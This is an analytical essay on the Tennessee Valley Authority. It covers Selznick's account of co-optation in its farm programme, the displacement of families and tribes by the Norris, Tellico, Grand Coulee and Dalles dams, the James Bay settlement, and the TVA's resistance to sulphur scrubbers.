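In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders a visible role because it needs to look legitimate or get help reaching the public. The outsiders share responsibility for its work, but the organisation keeps the power to decide. For example, a council planning an unpopular road might put residents on an advisory committee that can discuss the landscaping but cannot stop the road.

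In informal co-optation, an organisation gives real influence over its decisions to outsiders who are powerful enough to seriously harm it, and usually neither side publicises the arrangement. The same council might quietly let the town's largest employer choose the route. Selznick found both types in the TVA's farm programme, and he thought the informal type had changed the agency more.

### How the colleges came to run the farm programme

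In August 1933 the TVA's three directors divided the work among themselves. Lilienthal took electricity, and Harcourt Morgan took farming and fertiliser. Morgan (no relation to the chairman, Arthur Morgan) had been president of the University of Tennessee, the state's land-grant college. Land-grant colleges are state institutions, founded with federal help, that teach and research agriculture. Each runs an Extension Service, which places an adviser called a county agent in most rural counties.

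In 1934 the TVA signed an agreement with the US Department of Agriculture and the land-grant colleges of the seven Valley states. The colleges would carry out the TVA's work with farmers, and the TVA would pay for the extra staff. Harcourt Morgan filled the TVA's agricultural department largely with people from these colleges. The department's staff came to see it as their job to protect this arrangement, including from other TVA departments.

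County agents therefore had a large say in which farms tried the free fertiliser. Many of them worked closely with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's most powerful farm organisation. Farmers had formed many of its county branches to support the agents' work, and its members were mostly the more prosperous landowners. Its president, Edward O'Neal, came from near Muscle Shoals in northern Alabama and had long wanted the site to produce cheap fertiliser.

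Congress gave the TVA a broad duty to improve the Valley. The TVA passed its farm work to the colleges, the colleges passed it to the county agents, and the agents depended on the goodwill of leading farmers. Each relied on the next for local knowledge and cooperation, so those farmers ended up with much of the influence without anyone having to bribe an official or break a rule.

Ordinary farmers had a more limited role. The trial farms led to county soil associations, which Selznick treated as a case of formal co-optation. Farmers joined the associations and helped to run them, but the agents guided the main decisions. By mid-1949 they covered 115 of the Valley's 125 counties, and they mainly bought and handled fertiliser. This work was useful but much narrower than the self-government Lilienthal described.

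### What the colleges' influence changed

Selznick traced the effects well beyond fertiliser distribution. The colleges saw two other New Deal farm agencies as rivals, and the TVA's agricultural staff sided with the colleges against both.

The Farm Security Administration lent money to tenants and poor farmers and helped some of them buy land. The Farm Bureau was hostile to it, partly because tenants with other sources of credit were less dependent on their landlords. The Soil Conservation Service sent its own technicians to farms and encouraged farmers to form conservation districts, which gave them a source of advice independent of the county agent. The TVA's agricultural staff tried to keep both agencies from becoming established in the Valley, even though rural poverty and erosion were two of the main reasons for creating the TVA.

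The TVA and the colleges argued that many farmers were too poor to keep up conservation measures unless their incomes also rose, so it made sense to deal with the whole farm through one adviser. Because of this preference, conservation districts spread more slowly in the Valley than in much of the country. By about 1950 they covered every Valley county in Alabama but only some of those in Tennessee and North Carolina.

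The colleges' allies also changed the TVA's policy on land around its reservoirs. At first the agency bought a wide strip beyond the waterline to plant trees, prevent erosion and give the public access to the shore. The agricultural staff objected that this took good land away from farmers. Foresters and planners elsewhere in the TVA defended public ownership, but the agricultural staff gradually prevailed, and by the early 1940s the TVA was buying little more than it needed to operate the reservoirs. The new policy kept more land in farming, and it let private owners, rather than the public, gain from the higher value of lakeside land.

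Selznick found this case the most revealing because the colleges had no formal authority over reservoirs. The TVA had given them control of one programme to win their support, and people loyal to them then used their positions inside the agency to change another programme.

### Tenants and Black farmers

The trial farms suited owners much better than tenants. A participating farmer had to plan for the whole farm over several years, but many southern tenants had only a one-year agreement with their landlord, often unwritten. A tenant who improved the soil might also have to leave before he benefited. Most of the benefits could therefore go to landowners even without a rule excluding tenants.

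Black farmers were excluded more directly. Southern states ran separate land-grant colleges for Black students, with much less money than the white ones. The TVA made its agreements with the white colleges, so Black colleges had almost no part in the programme, and Black farmers had to rely on an Extension Service that employed few Black agents. Selznick thought this followed from the decision to work through existing institutions. A federal agency that delegates its work to segregated colleges will reproduce segregation even if its directors oppose it.

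The TVA also discriminated in areas it controlled directly. It built the model town of Norris, Tennessee, for workers on its first large dam and did not allow Black families to live there. Its stated policy was to hire Black workers in proportion to their share of the local population, but it gave most of them unskilled jobs. Charles Houston and John P. Davis investigated for the civil rights organisation NAACP and published their findings in 1934 as "TVA: Lily-White Reconstruction". In *TVA and Black Americans* (1990), the historian Nancy Grant concluded that the agency's planning had mostly preserved the existing racial order.

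These facts also complicate Lilienthal's evidence on labour. Several of the craft unions that negotiated with the TVA barred Black workers from membership or from skilled work. Collective bargaining gave white craftsmen real influence over their employer, and some used it to protect jobs that Black workers could not get.

Lilienthal's doctrine offered no remedy for this. Local institutions could represent "the people" only if all the people could take part in them, and in the 1930s most Black residents of the South could not even vote. Only the national authority in his scheme could have corrected the problem, for example by making equal treatment a condition of the colleges' funding, but the TVA chose not to use it that way.

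### Why the bargain may have protected the power programme

Selznick thought that by giving way on farming, the TVA's leaders gained protection for the electricity programme, which mattered more to Lilienthal. He therefore did not think they had simply been weak.

The TVA needed allies in the 1930s. Private utilities were fighting it in court, and the dispute over territory continued until 1939, when Wendell Willkie's company sold its main Tennessee business to the TVA. Southern members of Congress could help or hurt the agency, and many of them listened to the Farm Bureau and the colleges. If the TVA had sent its own staff to organise tenants, those groups might well have joined the utilities in opposing it. Running the farm programme also gave the colleges a reason to defend the TVA, which paid for it.

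The bargain extended to the TVA's board, where Lilienthal and Harcourt Morgan usually voted together and so outvoted Arthur Morgan. Lilienthal left farming to Harcourt Morgan, who in return let him run the electricity program.

According to Selznick, the grass-roots doctrine helped hold the arrangement together. The TVA used it to assure southern politicians that it would respect local institutions. The doctrine also gave the agency a principled reason to resist officials in Washington, such as Interior Secretary Harold Ickes, who wanted to bring it under a federal department, and it let the staff describe a political compromise as democratic. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance*, a recent essay on Lilienthal, makes a similar criticism. It praises his ability to present prosperity as a moral cause but warns that he also presented self-serving compromises as ideals.

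The argument is plausible, though it rests on inference. The Farm Bureau already wanted cheap fertiliser, so it might have supported the TVA even with less control over the farm programme. Towns that wanted cheap electricity also supported the TVA and had their own influence in Congress. Selznick shows that the farm alliance was useful to the power programme, but not that the programme would have failed without it.

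### Replies to Selznick

Rexford Tugwell and Edward Banfield accepted most of Selznick's findings in a 1950 review, "Grass Roots Democracy: Myth or Reality?", but judged the TVA more harshly than he had. They thought it had given up regional planning so early that from 1936 it deserved to be called a power production and flood control corporation. Tugwell was not neutral, since he had led the Resettlement Administration, the forerunner of the Farm Security Administration that the TVA's agricultural staff opposed. But their complaint fits the agency's later history, in which electricity came to dominate almost everything else.

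Richard Colignon challenged Selznick's explanation more than his facts. Selznick often wrote as if the TVA were an organism that had needs and adapted to its surroundings to survive. Betz notes that many critics had accused Selznick of treating the organisation as more real than the people in it. In *Power Plays*, Colignon instead explained the agency's early history through conflicts among New Dealers, networks of political allies and what the book's publisher, SUNY Press, calls "ruthless domination".

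This difference affects who was responsible. If the TVA had to satisfy the colleges to survive, its directors had little choice. On Colignon's account, particular people won a series of fights they could have lost. The order of events supports him. Harcourt Morgan took charge of farming within months of the TVA's founding, before the agency had faced much opposition from farm groups. He was one of the colleges' own leaders and he designed the farm programme, so the colleges did not have to pressure an independent programme from outside.

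Erwin Hargrove's *Prisoners of Myth* (1994) follows the TVA's leaders from 1933 to 1990 and also gives more weight to individuals. It treats grass-roots democracy as a myth, meaning a story that gives an organisation its purpose. The story helped Lilienthal inspire the staff and win admirers around the world. Later managers inherited the belief that the TVA naturally acted for the people of the Valley, which made it harder for them to see that the agency's plans had diverged from what residents wanted.

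There is some evidence from the 1970s that the TVA's managers lacked good channels to ordinary residents. According to American Heritage, farmers, ratepayers, unions and owners of strip-mined land across seven states were in revolt against the TVA while national politicians were again holding it up as a model. The magazine describes the agency as almost under siege and puzzled by the amount of criticism. Managers who were in close touch with residents would probably have been less surprised.

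Lilienthal's defenders have pointed to gains that Selznick's focus on farming left out. In the 1940s, people throughout the Valley resisted an attempt by Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee to give Congress more control over the TVA's staff and finances. The Virginia Quarterly Review saw this resistance as proof that the doctrine had succeeded. It shows that the agency was popular, but it is weaker evidence of democracy, because Selznick's theory also predicts that groups with a share in a programme will defend it.

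The gains in local government are harder to dismiss, because towns acquired utilities that they owned and knew how to run, and many still have them. Selznick studied the utility boards far less closely than he studied the colleges, so his findings about farming do not show that the TVA's whole claim to local participation was false.

Selznick's account of the farm programme has held up best. The formal agreements with the colleges are on public record, and later research on race supports what he wrote about exclusion. It is less certain that the TVA consciously gave up control of the farm programme to win support for its electricity programme, and Colignon's chronology suggests that part of the arrangement was in place before anyone needed to bargain for it. Selznick's broadest claim, that the alliance shaped the character of the entire agency, is the weakest. The change in reservoir policy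 supports it, but there were strong reasons to expand the electricity programme regardless of the alliance.

### When farmers helped to make policy

Between 1938 and 1942 the Department of Agriculture took a different approach from the TVA's and tried to involve farmers in deciding what its programmes should do. It worked with the same colleges and county agents as the TVA, which makes it a useful comparison.

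Local farmer committees had helped to run the department's price and income support programmes since 1933. The political scientist Reed Frischknecht called this committee system the only thoroughgoing attempt to make federal administration more democratic. But the farmers were carrying out policies that other people had made. Gilbert (1996), in *Democratic Planning in Agricultural Policy*, puts the TVA's grass-roots work in the same category and argues that the county planning programme went further, because it asked farmers to help formulate policy.

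Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, wanted farmers to make the decisions, with advice from experts. He and his colleagues set up committees at the community, county and state levels. A typical county committee had 17 farm men and five farm women, along with the county agent and local officials from the main farm agencies. Farmers were in the majority, and the committee included the officials who would have to act on its recommendations.

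Each committee began by mapping its county. In Parke County, Indiana, 24 farmers worked with a land specialist, a farm management expert and the county agent to sort all the land into five classes, from good farmland to land not worth farming. They took the draft map to 13 township meetings of three to eight hours each and revised it to reflect what people there knew about the soil. They concluded that well under half of the county's 280,000 acres should remain in crops, a surprising result for a county with better farmland than average.

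A finished plan could change what federal agencies did. Farmers in Teton County, Montana, decided that land producing less than seven bushels of wheat an acre was unfit for ploughing, and found 20,000 acres of it. Their committee asked the agency that paid farmers to limit production to stop counting this land as cropland. The committee also asked the federal lenders to lend on this land only if the owner kept it as grass, and encouraged the county to raise taxes on poor land that farmers continued to plough.

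Some committees took up problems that the TVA's farm programme had largely avoided. One Alabama committee, in a county where three-quarters of farmers were tenants, encouraged landlords to put leases in writing. In Greene County, Georgia, the number of families helped by the Farm Security Administration grew from 146 to 535 under the planning programme. Black families there had their own county agent, but those who borrowed from the Administration earned an average of $600 in 1941, compared with $850 for white borrowers.

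The programme grew quickly. Nearly 2,200 counties, two-thirds of the national total, had committees by 1942, and about 280,000 people attended local planning meetings in 1941. But only 789 counties had finished their maps by then. Gilbert considers places like Teton and Greene exceptional and thinks the programme probably achieved little in many others. The department also did not find a way to turn thousands of county plans into national policy.

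The committees were also far from representative. Members tended to be wealthier landowners, and in the South they were almost always white, even where most farmers were Black tenants or sharecroppers. Gilbert says they resembled the farmers who already used the Extension Service. This supports Selznick's argument, because a different programme that relied on the same county agents had the same bias. The department's planners admitted the problem and recommended wider nominations and more open elections. More counties were adopting these changes when the programme ended.

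Farmers' influence was limited even within the committees. Officials usually set the agenda, did the research and wrote the reports, which the farmers then reviewed. But the farmers didn't always approve them. At a 1941 meeting of Mississippi's state committee, the farmer members refused to accept some of the recommendations in a planning report and quarreled openly with the officials.

Congress cut off the money by the middle of 1942. The Farm Bureau and other groups of larger farmers saw the committees as a threat to their control of farm policy, and a coalition of midwestern Republicans and southern Democrats took their side. The same kind of opposition later weakened the Farm Security Administration, which Congress abolished in 1946.

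This outcome makes the TVA's choice easier to understand. The danger Selznick described was real, because the Farm Bureau and its allies could destroy a programme that bypassed them. The TVA's farm programme survived mostly by leaving existing leaders in charge, while county planning, which gave farmers a stronger voice, lasted four years. The county planners had built committees across most of rural America before they had enough support in Congress to protect the committees.

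### A test for claims of participation

Both farm programmes show that meeting and attendance counts, which public bodies often cite, are a poor measure of influence. It is more useful to ask who may set the agenda, who can see the evidence behind a proposal, who can change the outcome by refusing, and who can appeal to somebody outside the organisation.

The table applies these questions to the groups in this section, as things stood around 1940.

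| Group | Set the agenda | See the evidence | Refuse | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmers in the TVA's trials | No, mainly the colleges and county agents | Yes, for results on local farms | Only their own participation | No regular route |
| Towns buying TVA power | Partly, for their own local service | Partly, but the TVA calculated its own costs | Yes, before signing a contract | Limited, mostly to disputes over the contract |
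| Craft unions | Yes, on pay and conditions | Yes, for wages paid elsewhere | Yes, by withholding agreement | Yes, to the Secretary of Labor on wages |
| County planning committees | Partly, though officials usually prepared it | Yes, and members helped to collect it | Yes, they could reject a recommendation | No way to make Washington act |

The unions are the strongest example of grass-roots democracy at the TVA, largely because they had a legal right of appeal and an organisation that the TVA did not control. The trial farmers are the weakest, even though Lilienthal relied on them heavily to illustrate his doctrine. The present TVA is not an especially strong example either. The invited working group on its latest long-term plan saw a good deal of evidence but could not block the result, and Welton and colleagues judge the modern agency "deficient in realizing the democratic ethos of the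 TVA Act".

The four questions need separate answers for each group that a programme affects. In 1940 a white landowner in northern Alabama could talk to the county agent about which farms should get free fertiliser, inspect the results next door and complain through the Farm Bureau if he disliked them. A Black tenant on the same land usually had none of these options.

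## Who lost homes and land, and what were they given?

Families living where the TVA planned a reservoir had to leave. Landowners could dispute only the price of their land, and tenants had no land to sell. Native American tribes lost land and fishing grounds to the dams on the Columbia River, and some waited more than half a century for a substantial settlement.

### How the TVA set its price

*Land Acquisition Policies and Proceedings in TVA*, a 1949 paper by McCarthy, one of the TVA's lawyers, describes how the TVA used its power of compulsory purchase. Staff first studied the whole reservoir area, including soils, crop yields and at least ten years of land sales. Several appraisers separately valued the same sample of farms, and a committee compared the results to settle on a common standard. An appraiser then visited each farm, and the owner could accompany him. After the committee reviewed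 the valuation, the TVA made a single offer, which it changed only if it had made an error or missed something of value. It called this policy "no price trading".

If the owner refused, the TVA could file a "declaration of taking" in federal court and deposit what it thought the land was worth. The government immediately owned the land, and the remaining dispute was usually about money. Three commissioners heard evidence and set the price. Either side could appeal to federal district judges and then to an appeals court, but no jury took part.

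Congress had left out juries to protect the government from extravagant awards. The chairman of the House committee had heard of a small lot on the New England coast that commissioners valued at about $1,100 and a jury valued at $44,000. Congress repealed the commissioner system in 1968, according to a note in the US Code's *Condemnation proceedings; institution by Corporation; venue* (2021).

A fixed price was defensible because haggling favours owners who can afford to wait. McCarthy reported that only about 3 percent of tracts went to condemnation, and that the final price in those cases averaged about 15 percent above the TVA's appraisal. He took this as a sign that the offers were fair, but it could equally mean that owners thought a fight was not worth the trouble. On a $4,000 farm, a 15 percent gain would be $600 before legal fees. One 71-year-old farmer told Congress that he would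 sign a contract he considered unfair because he did not want to spend his last years on a lawsuit.

The historian Wayne Moore reports that testimony in Southern Exposure (1995) and describes the land buyers much more harshly. He says they approached distant banks, absentee owners and heavily mortgaged farmers first, which left the remaining families increasingly isolated. He also says that appraisers did cursory fieldwork, priced land by soil type and did not consider comparable sales until after 1959, which directly contradicts McCarthy. Neither man was neutral, since McCarthy worked for the TVA and Moore's father had been forced to sell his farm to it in 1942.

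According to Moore, the TVA's own economists estimated that its legal powers let it buy land for about 60 percent of what a private buyer would have paid. But a private company that needed every farm in a valley would have had to pay the last few owners far more than the usual price, so the estimate does not show that the TVA paid 60 percent of an ordinary sale price.

Timing probably hurt many owners more. The TVA based many of its offers on appraisals from the mid-1930s, when farm prices were very low. Sellers then had to look for new farms in a rising market, competing with their former neighbours. Some also had their house on a hillside and their best fields by the river, which made it harder to keep farming what was left. The TVA's policy was to buy the whole farm if the remainder could not support a family, but a farmer displaced by the Chickamauga Dam told Congress that it had left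 him with upland too poor to live on.

Other federal agencies may have been less generous. *TVA Land Acquisition Experience Applied to Dams in the Missouri Basin* (Kristjanson, 1953) compared the TVA with the Army's engineers. The Army offered the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The TVA aimed to leave owners at least as well off as before, so its appraisers could allow for the cost of moving and starting again. The TVA's standard was better in principle, but it depended on the appraisers' judgement, and owners got no separate payment for these costs that they could check.

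### The road at Fontana

The Fontana Dam in North Carolina cut off 44,000 acres of mountain land by flooding its only road. Replacing the road would have cost about $1.4 million, roughly twice the value of the land. The TVA instead bought the land, most of which would stay dry, and gave it to the Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Six owners argued that the law did not allow this. The Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously in 1946 because it read the TVA's powers as covering the development of the whole region, not only dams.

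McCarthy wrote that the arrangement had satisfied all parties. Swain County received $400,000 to pay off the debt on its old road, and in 1943 the federal government also promised to build a new one through the park after the war, partly so that families could reach their cemeteries. But the government built only a few miles. In 2010 it agreed to pay the county $52 million instead, and it made the last payment in 2018.

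### How many families moved

Norris Dam, the first dam the TVA built, displaced between 3,000 and 3,500 families. Moore gives the lower figure, drawing on Michael McDonald and John Muldowny's standard history of the removals, *TVA and the Dispossessed*. Loyola University Chicago's *Norris, TN* gives 3,500 families, or 15,750 people. In *Norris Dam and the Birth of TVA* (Schaffer 1981), the TVA's own historian also gives 3,500 families, but later refers to "between three and four thousand residents", almost certainly meaning families.

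Estimates for the whole system vary more. Appalachia Bare's *Flooding of Hallowed Ground* cites 13,449 families removed from sixteen reservoir areas by 1946. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says about 15,000 families, and Moore says 16,500 families, or some 82,000 people, by 1945. The counts may cover different reservoirs, and some may leave out families who moved before a caseworker reached them. Later projects displaced more families, including 949 that the TVA removed in the 1960s to create Land Between the Lakes, a recreation area in Kentucky and Tennessee.

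The TVA also moved the dead. Its page TVA's *Relocated Cemeteries* says that it investigated more than 69,000 graves and relocated over 20,000.

### Owners were paid, tenants were advised

At Norris, 69 percent of the people removed were landowners. On average, the owners had lived in their communities for 35 years and the tenants for 15 to 20. Owners received cash and help finding another farm. Tenants received no payment, even though they lost both their homes and their work, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Displacement*.

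Tenants were entitled to advice. Caseworkers interviewed each household, recorded its needs and looked for a suitable place for it to move to. But Moore found that the TVA, which had a budget of tens of millions of dollars, gave resettlement only $8,000 and 13 staff. One employee wrote that having to leave would make tenants find their own solutions.

Payments to owners could even make things worse for tenants. The TVA paid landlords for their land, but those payments did not provide tenants with another place to farm. A landlord who used the money to buy a smaller farm, or who bought none, no longer needed as many families to work the land.

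Some families resisted. Mattie Randolph, who lived near the Norris reservoir, kept TVA staff off the property and threatened them with a shotgun, according to the National Archives' *Relocation of Mattie Randolph and Family*. According to the TVA caseworkers' notes, the party that finally came for the family included local police and had a wagon and truck ready to carry away their belongings.

### Where the families went

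About 60 percent of the Norris families resettled in the same five counties. They wanted to stay near relatives, but the land there was already crowded and poor, and the reservoir had just taken some of the best of it. Most families thought their new house was nicer than the old one, and about one family in five had a member who found work with the TVA.

Displaced families' social lives suffered. McDonald and Muldowny report a follow-up survey in which 93 percent of tenants and 80 percent of owners no longer took part in church suppers, community singing and similar events. The share who never attended church rose from 4 to 23 percent. Loyola University Chicago's *Class, Race and Displacement* treats these results as a sign of lost community, which seems fair because churches organised much of rural social life.

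The best evidence on how displacement affected work comes from Alabama. Harris and Van Leeuwen (2025), in *The Socioeconomic Effects of Forced Displacement*, transcribed the TVA's files on more than 6,000 displaced families there and traced as many as they could through the census. They then compared changes in displaced people's circumstances by 1940 with changes among other people in the same counties. Displaced men became about 7 percent more likely to have a job and 13.6 percent more likely to do unskilled work. Rents rose by about 25 percent for displaced families renting non-farm homes.

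Harris and Van Leeuwen conclude that the move benefited displaced families overall. They estimate a gain of about $929 by combining the average income from unskilled work with the change in rent. This estimate is very rough because it leaves out the cost of moving and the loss of land, food grown at home and help from neighbours. The sample is also skewed, since they found only about 62 percent of the families in the 1930 census and about 40 percent of those again in 1940, and the people they traced tended to be richer and whiter than the rest. Renters made most of the employment gains, and displaced owners did much worse. This makes sense because a tenant might exchange insecure farm work for a wage, while an owner who took the same job had given up a farm.

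### Black families

In a 1998 article, the historian Melissa Walker studied the removal of Black families and found that the TVA's programmes favoured prosperous landowners of both races, who could choose between another farm and a move to town. Poorer families often had to take low-skilled industrial jobs. These jobs raised many families' standard of living, but some would have preferred to keep farming.

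Black families, who made up about 5 percent of the people removed for Norris, also faced discrimination. The all-white removal staff generally gave them less help than it gave white families. Black residents had churches and close networks of mutual help, which the removals scattered. But white residents had shut them out of local government and other institutions, so caseworkers assumed that they had no community to lose and repeatedly wrote that a Black family took "no part in the affairs of the community". The same habit of treating white institutions as the whole community had kept Black farmers out of most of the TVA's farm programme.

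Even at a fair price per acre, a very small owner could receive too little to replace their home. A white resident of the Norris area remembered a Black woman with a cottage and about three acres, where she grew vegetables and kept chickens. The TVA valued the land at $60 to $70 an acre, or about $200 in total. She had no car, and that sum was unlikely to buy her another home with a garden near people she knew.

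Some Black landowners recovered. The Progressive describes one family, the Isoms, who moved closer to Morristown, Tennessee, and continued to farm successfully. In Alabama, Harris and Van Leeuwen found that displacement drew Black men into the workforce more than it did white men, but also pushed them further into unskilled jobs outside farming. Rents may also have risen more for Black families, but the difference was not statistically significant.

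### Tellico, a dam that barely needed to exist

By the 1960s the TVA had dammed the best sites. It justified the Tellico Dam, on the Little Tennessee River, mainly by the recreation and industry that a new lake might attract. The dam would have no generators and would only divert water through a canal to turbines at a neighbouring dam. The TVA bought about 38,000 acres for a reservoir of roughly 16,000, because it planned to sell much of the shore to developers and build a model town called Timberlake. About 350 families had to leave their farms, partly to make room for this development.

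Construction of the dam began in 1967. Farmers, anglers and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opposed it, and an environmental lawsuit delayed it for nearly two years. In 1973 the biologist David Etnier found a small fish called the snail darter in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act later that year, and the dam's opponents sued under it.

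In June 1978, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *TVA v. Hill* to protect the fish. The dam was nearly complete and had cost more than $100 million, but the Act barred federal agencies from destroying the habitat of an endangered species and made no exception for projects already under way. The Court refused to weigh the fish's survival against the dam's cost because it held that Congress had already made that choice.

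Congress responded by creating a committee of senior officials who could grant exemptions. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused one for Tellico, mainly on economic grounds. Even without counting the money already spent, its staff put the costs of finishing the dam at about $7.2 million a year, including the value of the farmland, and the benefits at about $6.5 million.

Tellico's supporters in Congress then bypassed the committee. In June 1979 Representative John Duncan of Tennessee offered an amendment to a spending bill, and the House accepted it in less than a minute without having the text read. The amendment ordered the TVA to finish the dam regardless of the Endangered Species Act "or any other law". The Senate narrowly agreed, and President Carter signed the bill in September.

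Congress also hurt the Cherokee when it exempted Tellico Dam from the laws protecting historic sites. The valley contained Chota, their eighteenth-century capital, along with burial grounds and places where people still gathered medicinal plants. The Cherokee had ceded the land in 1819, so they could not claim compensation as owners. That left them with only a constitutional claim to religious freedom. *Marshals Evict Last 2 Farmers At Tellico Dam; Widow Packs Her Belongings* reports that the courts rejected requests to keep the dam's gates open, including two to individual Supreme Court justices. In 1980 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the Cherokee had not shown that the valley was central to their religion.

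Marshals evicted the last landowners at the Tellico Dam site in November 1979. Jean Ritchey, whose father had lost his own land to an earlier TVA dam, watched workers bulldoze her house after a ten-year fight. The TVA closed the dam's gates later that month. It never built Timberlake, the town it had planned beside the reservoir, though a retirement community and some industry eventually came to the shore.

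### Grand Coulee and Celilo Falls

The Bureau of Reclamation built Grand Coulee Dam on the Columbia between 1933 and 1942, and Bonneville sells the dam's electricity. The reservoir flooded about 21,000 acres of river land belonging to the Colville and Spokane tribes. It covered the towns of Inchelium and Keller and drove some 2,000 people from their homes. The dam had no fish ladder, so it ended the salmon runs upstream, including the fishery at Kettle Falls. In June 1940 thousands of people gathered there for a three-day farewell they called the Ceremony of Tears.

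Congress authorised the government to take the tribes' land that same month, when the reservoir was already filling. The government paid the Colville Tribes about $63,000 and the Spokane Tribe about $4,700. These payments covered the land but not its value as a site for generating power. Under federal law, a private company using reservation land for a dam would have needed a licence and had to pay the tribe a yearly charge. The federal government needed no licence for its own dam, so it paid no yearly charge, which left the tribes worse off in this respect than if the dam had been private.

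The Colville filed a claim in 1951 and in 1978 won about $3.3 million for their lost fisheries. In 1994 Congress approved a settlement for the use of their land. The settlement gave them $53 million for past years and at least $15.25 million a year from Bonneville for as long as the dam produces power. The Spokane had missed the legal deadline for a similar claim and had to persuade Congress separately. In December 2019, nearly eighty years after they lost their land, Congress approved yearly payments to them of $6 million, later rising to $8 million.

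People had fished and traded at Celilo Falls, further down the Columbia, for at least 10,000 years. In treaties of 1855, the Yakama, Umatilla, Warm Springs and Nez Perce tribes kept the right to fish at their "usual and accustomed" places. The Army's engineers nevertheless built The Dalles Dam just downstream, and when they closed its gates on 10 March 1957, the rising water covered the falls within hours.

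This time the government negotiated before the flooding and paid the four tribes about $27 million. The sum was much larger than at Grand Coulee, largely because the tribes had treaties. But Congress had already approved the dam, so the tribes could negotiate the payment but could not stop the project. Officials based the payment on the market value of the yearly catch, which left out the falls' importance as a meeting place and a sacred site. Tommy Thompson, the chief at Celilo, refused to accept money for the falls. The tribes kept their treaty right to fish elsewhere on the river, and court rulings from 1969 onwards held that this right entitled them to a fair share of the salmon.

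### Why the Cree and Inuit got more

In April 1971 Quebec's premier, Robert Bourassa, announced a huge hydroelectric scheme on the rivers east of James Bay. The province created a development corporation to run it. About 10,000 Cree and Inuit lived in the region, and many of them depended on hunting and fishing. Some learned of the plan from the news.

The Cree and Inuit had a legal advantage that the Valley's farmers lacked. When Canada transferred the territory to Quebec in 1912, the province agreed to settle the native people's land rights, but by 1973 it had not done so. In January of that year the Supreme Court of Canada recognised in another case that such rights could exist without a treaty. In November, after hearing evidence from the Cree and Inuit of how they used the land, a Quebec judge, Albert Malouf, ordered all work to stop.

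A higher court suspended Malouf's order after a week, but the province and its lenders now knew that a later ruling might halt a project costing billions. That gave Quebec a reason to settle. The Cree had one too, because construction had resumed and they might still lose on appeal. In 1974 their villages formed a single council to negotiate for them, which made it harder for Quebec to make separate deals with each village, as the TVA's agents had done with farmers.

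The two sides signed the James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement on 11 November 1975, four and a half years after the announcement. The Cree and Inuit received C$225 million, ownership of about 14,000 square kilometres, and exclusive hunting and fishing rights over roughly 150,000 more. They also gained a guaranteed income for full-time hunters, a formal role in reviewing later projects, and control of their own schools and health services. The engineers moved one of the planned dams as well.

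The Cree and Inuit gave up their wider claims to about a million square kilometres of land, and some Inuit villages refused to accept the agreement. The new reservoirs also released mercury from flooded soil into the fish that people ate. Even so, the Cree and Inuit won far more than the families at Norris, mainly because they could threaten a costly delay and had organised to bargain together.

### Does the greater good answer the complaint?

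The TVA's defenders point out that leaving the Valley alone would also have hurt people. Floods regularly damaged Chattanooga, malaria was common along the lower river, and Schaffer notes that the Norris families earned less than $100 a year in cash. Many people who lost a farm later had electricity, a better house or a factory job.

These benefits were real, but many went to people who were not displaced. Flood control mainly benefited Chattanooga, while river farmers had relied on seasonal floods to enrich their soil. New reservoirs made malaria worse before the TVA brought it under control. Cash income also understates the living standards of families who grew most of their own food. A man from Birchwood, Tennessee, told Congress that his community already had electric light and asked how it could make a living without its best land.

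Economists often judge a project by the Kaldor–Hicks test, which it passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The test does not require the winners to pay. Suppose a dam is worth $100 to each of 10,000 households and costs each of 100 families $5,000. The gains are $1 million and the losses $500,000, so the dam passes. If each household paid $50, the families would recover everything and every household would still be $50 better off. But the dam counts as efficient even if the households pay nothing and each family loses $5,000.

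A large total benefit strengthens the case for generous compensation because it means there is money to pay for it. But a total doesn't show whether the displaced families were treated fairly, and Kline and Moretti left those families' losses out of their estimate. Kristjanson wrote in 1953 that the people harmed by river projects were usually not the ones who benefited. People who live near a data centre and face higher electricity bills can make a similar complaint.

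Market value also often falls short of full compensation. A family that has turned down offers at the market price evidently values its home more. People may not accept any price for some losses, such as a burial ground or Celilo Falls.

There is good reason not to give every household a veto, since one owner could then block a dam or demand most of its value. This is the main argument against requiring consent, but an authority can still bargain with a whole community. In the early 1990s the Cree campaigned against a second James Bay scheme, on the Great Whale River, and Quebec shelved it in 1994. In 2002 they accepted a different scheme, to divert the Rupert River, as part of a deal worth about C$3.5 billion over fifty years. Collective consent could still leave a minority to bear the harm. In 2006 the three Cree communities most affected by the diversion held their own votes, and large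 majorities opposed it.

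## Did public ownership make the TVA a safer operator?

The families at Norris and Tellico lost their homes to dams that worked as planned, but power stations can also harm people through pollution and accidents. The TVA's record gives little support for the idea that public ownership made it take fewer risks with people's health. A private owner can raise its profits by spending less on preventing such harm. The TVA has no shareholders, yet it fought costly pollution controls much as private utilities did, and regulators had more trouble punishing it.

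### The fight over sulphur scrubbers

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national limits on pollution in the air, and each state wrote a plan to meet them. The EPA wanted many coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas.

The TVA preferred two cheaper methods, tall chimneys and "intermittent controls". Environmental Law Reporter's *Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers* explains that tall chimneys spread the gas over a larger area, which lowers its concentration at ground level. A plant using intermittent controls switches to low-sulphur coal, or cuts its emissions in some other way, only when the weather traps pollution nearby. Both methods helped people living near the plant, but most of the sulphur still went into the air.

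The TVA estimated that scrubbers at its 12 coal plants would cost $150 million to $200 million a year, compared with $17 million for intermittent controls, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Big Rivers Electric Corp. v. EPA*. It later put the cost of meeting the sulphur rules at $375 million a year, enough to raise customers' costs by 17 percent, according to *High cost of clean air rules not fully justified*. The TVA argued that it had a public duty to provide affordable power as well as a healthy environment. So even without shareholders, it had a strong motive to save money, because Congress had told it to keep rates low and its customers expected low rates.

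Private utilities campaigned for tall chimneys too, but the TVA had an extra legal defence. It refused to apply to Kentucky for pollution permits, although it offered to supply the information on the application form. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal plants had to meet a state's pollution limits but did not need its permits. States could therefore set limits for the TVA but could not use permits, their main tool for enforcing the limits. In 1977 Congress made federal plants subject to state permit requirements.

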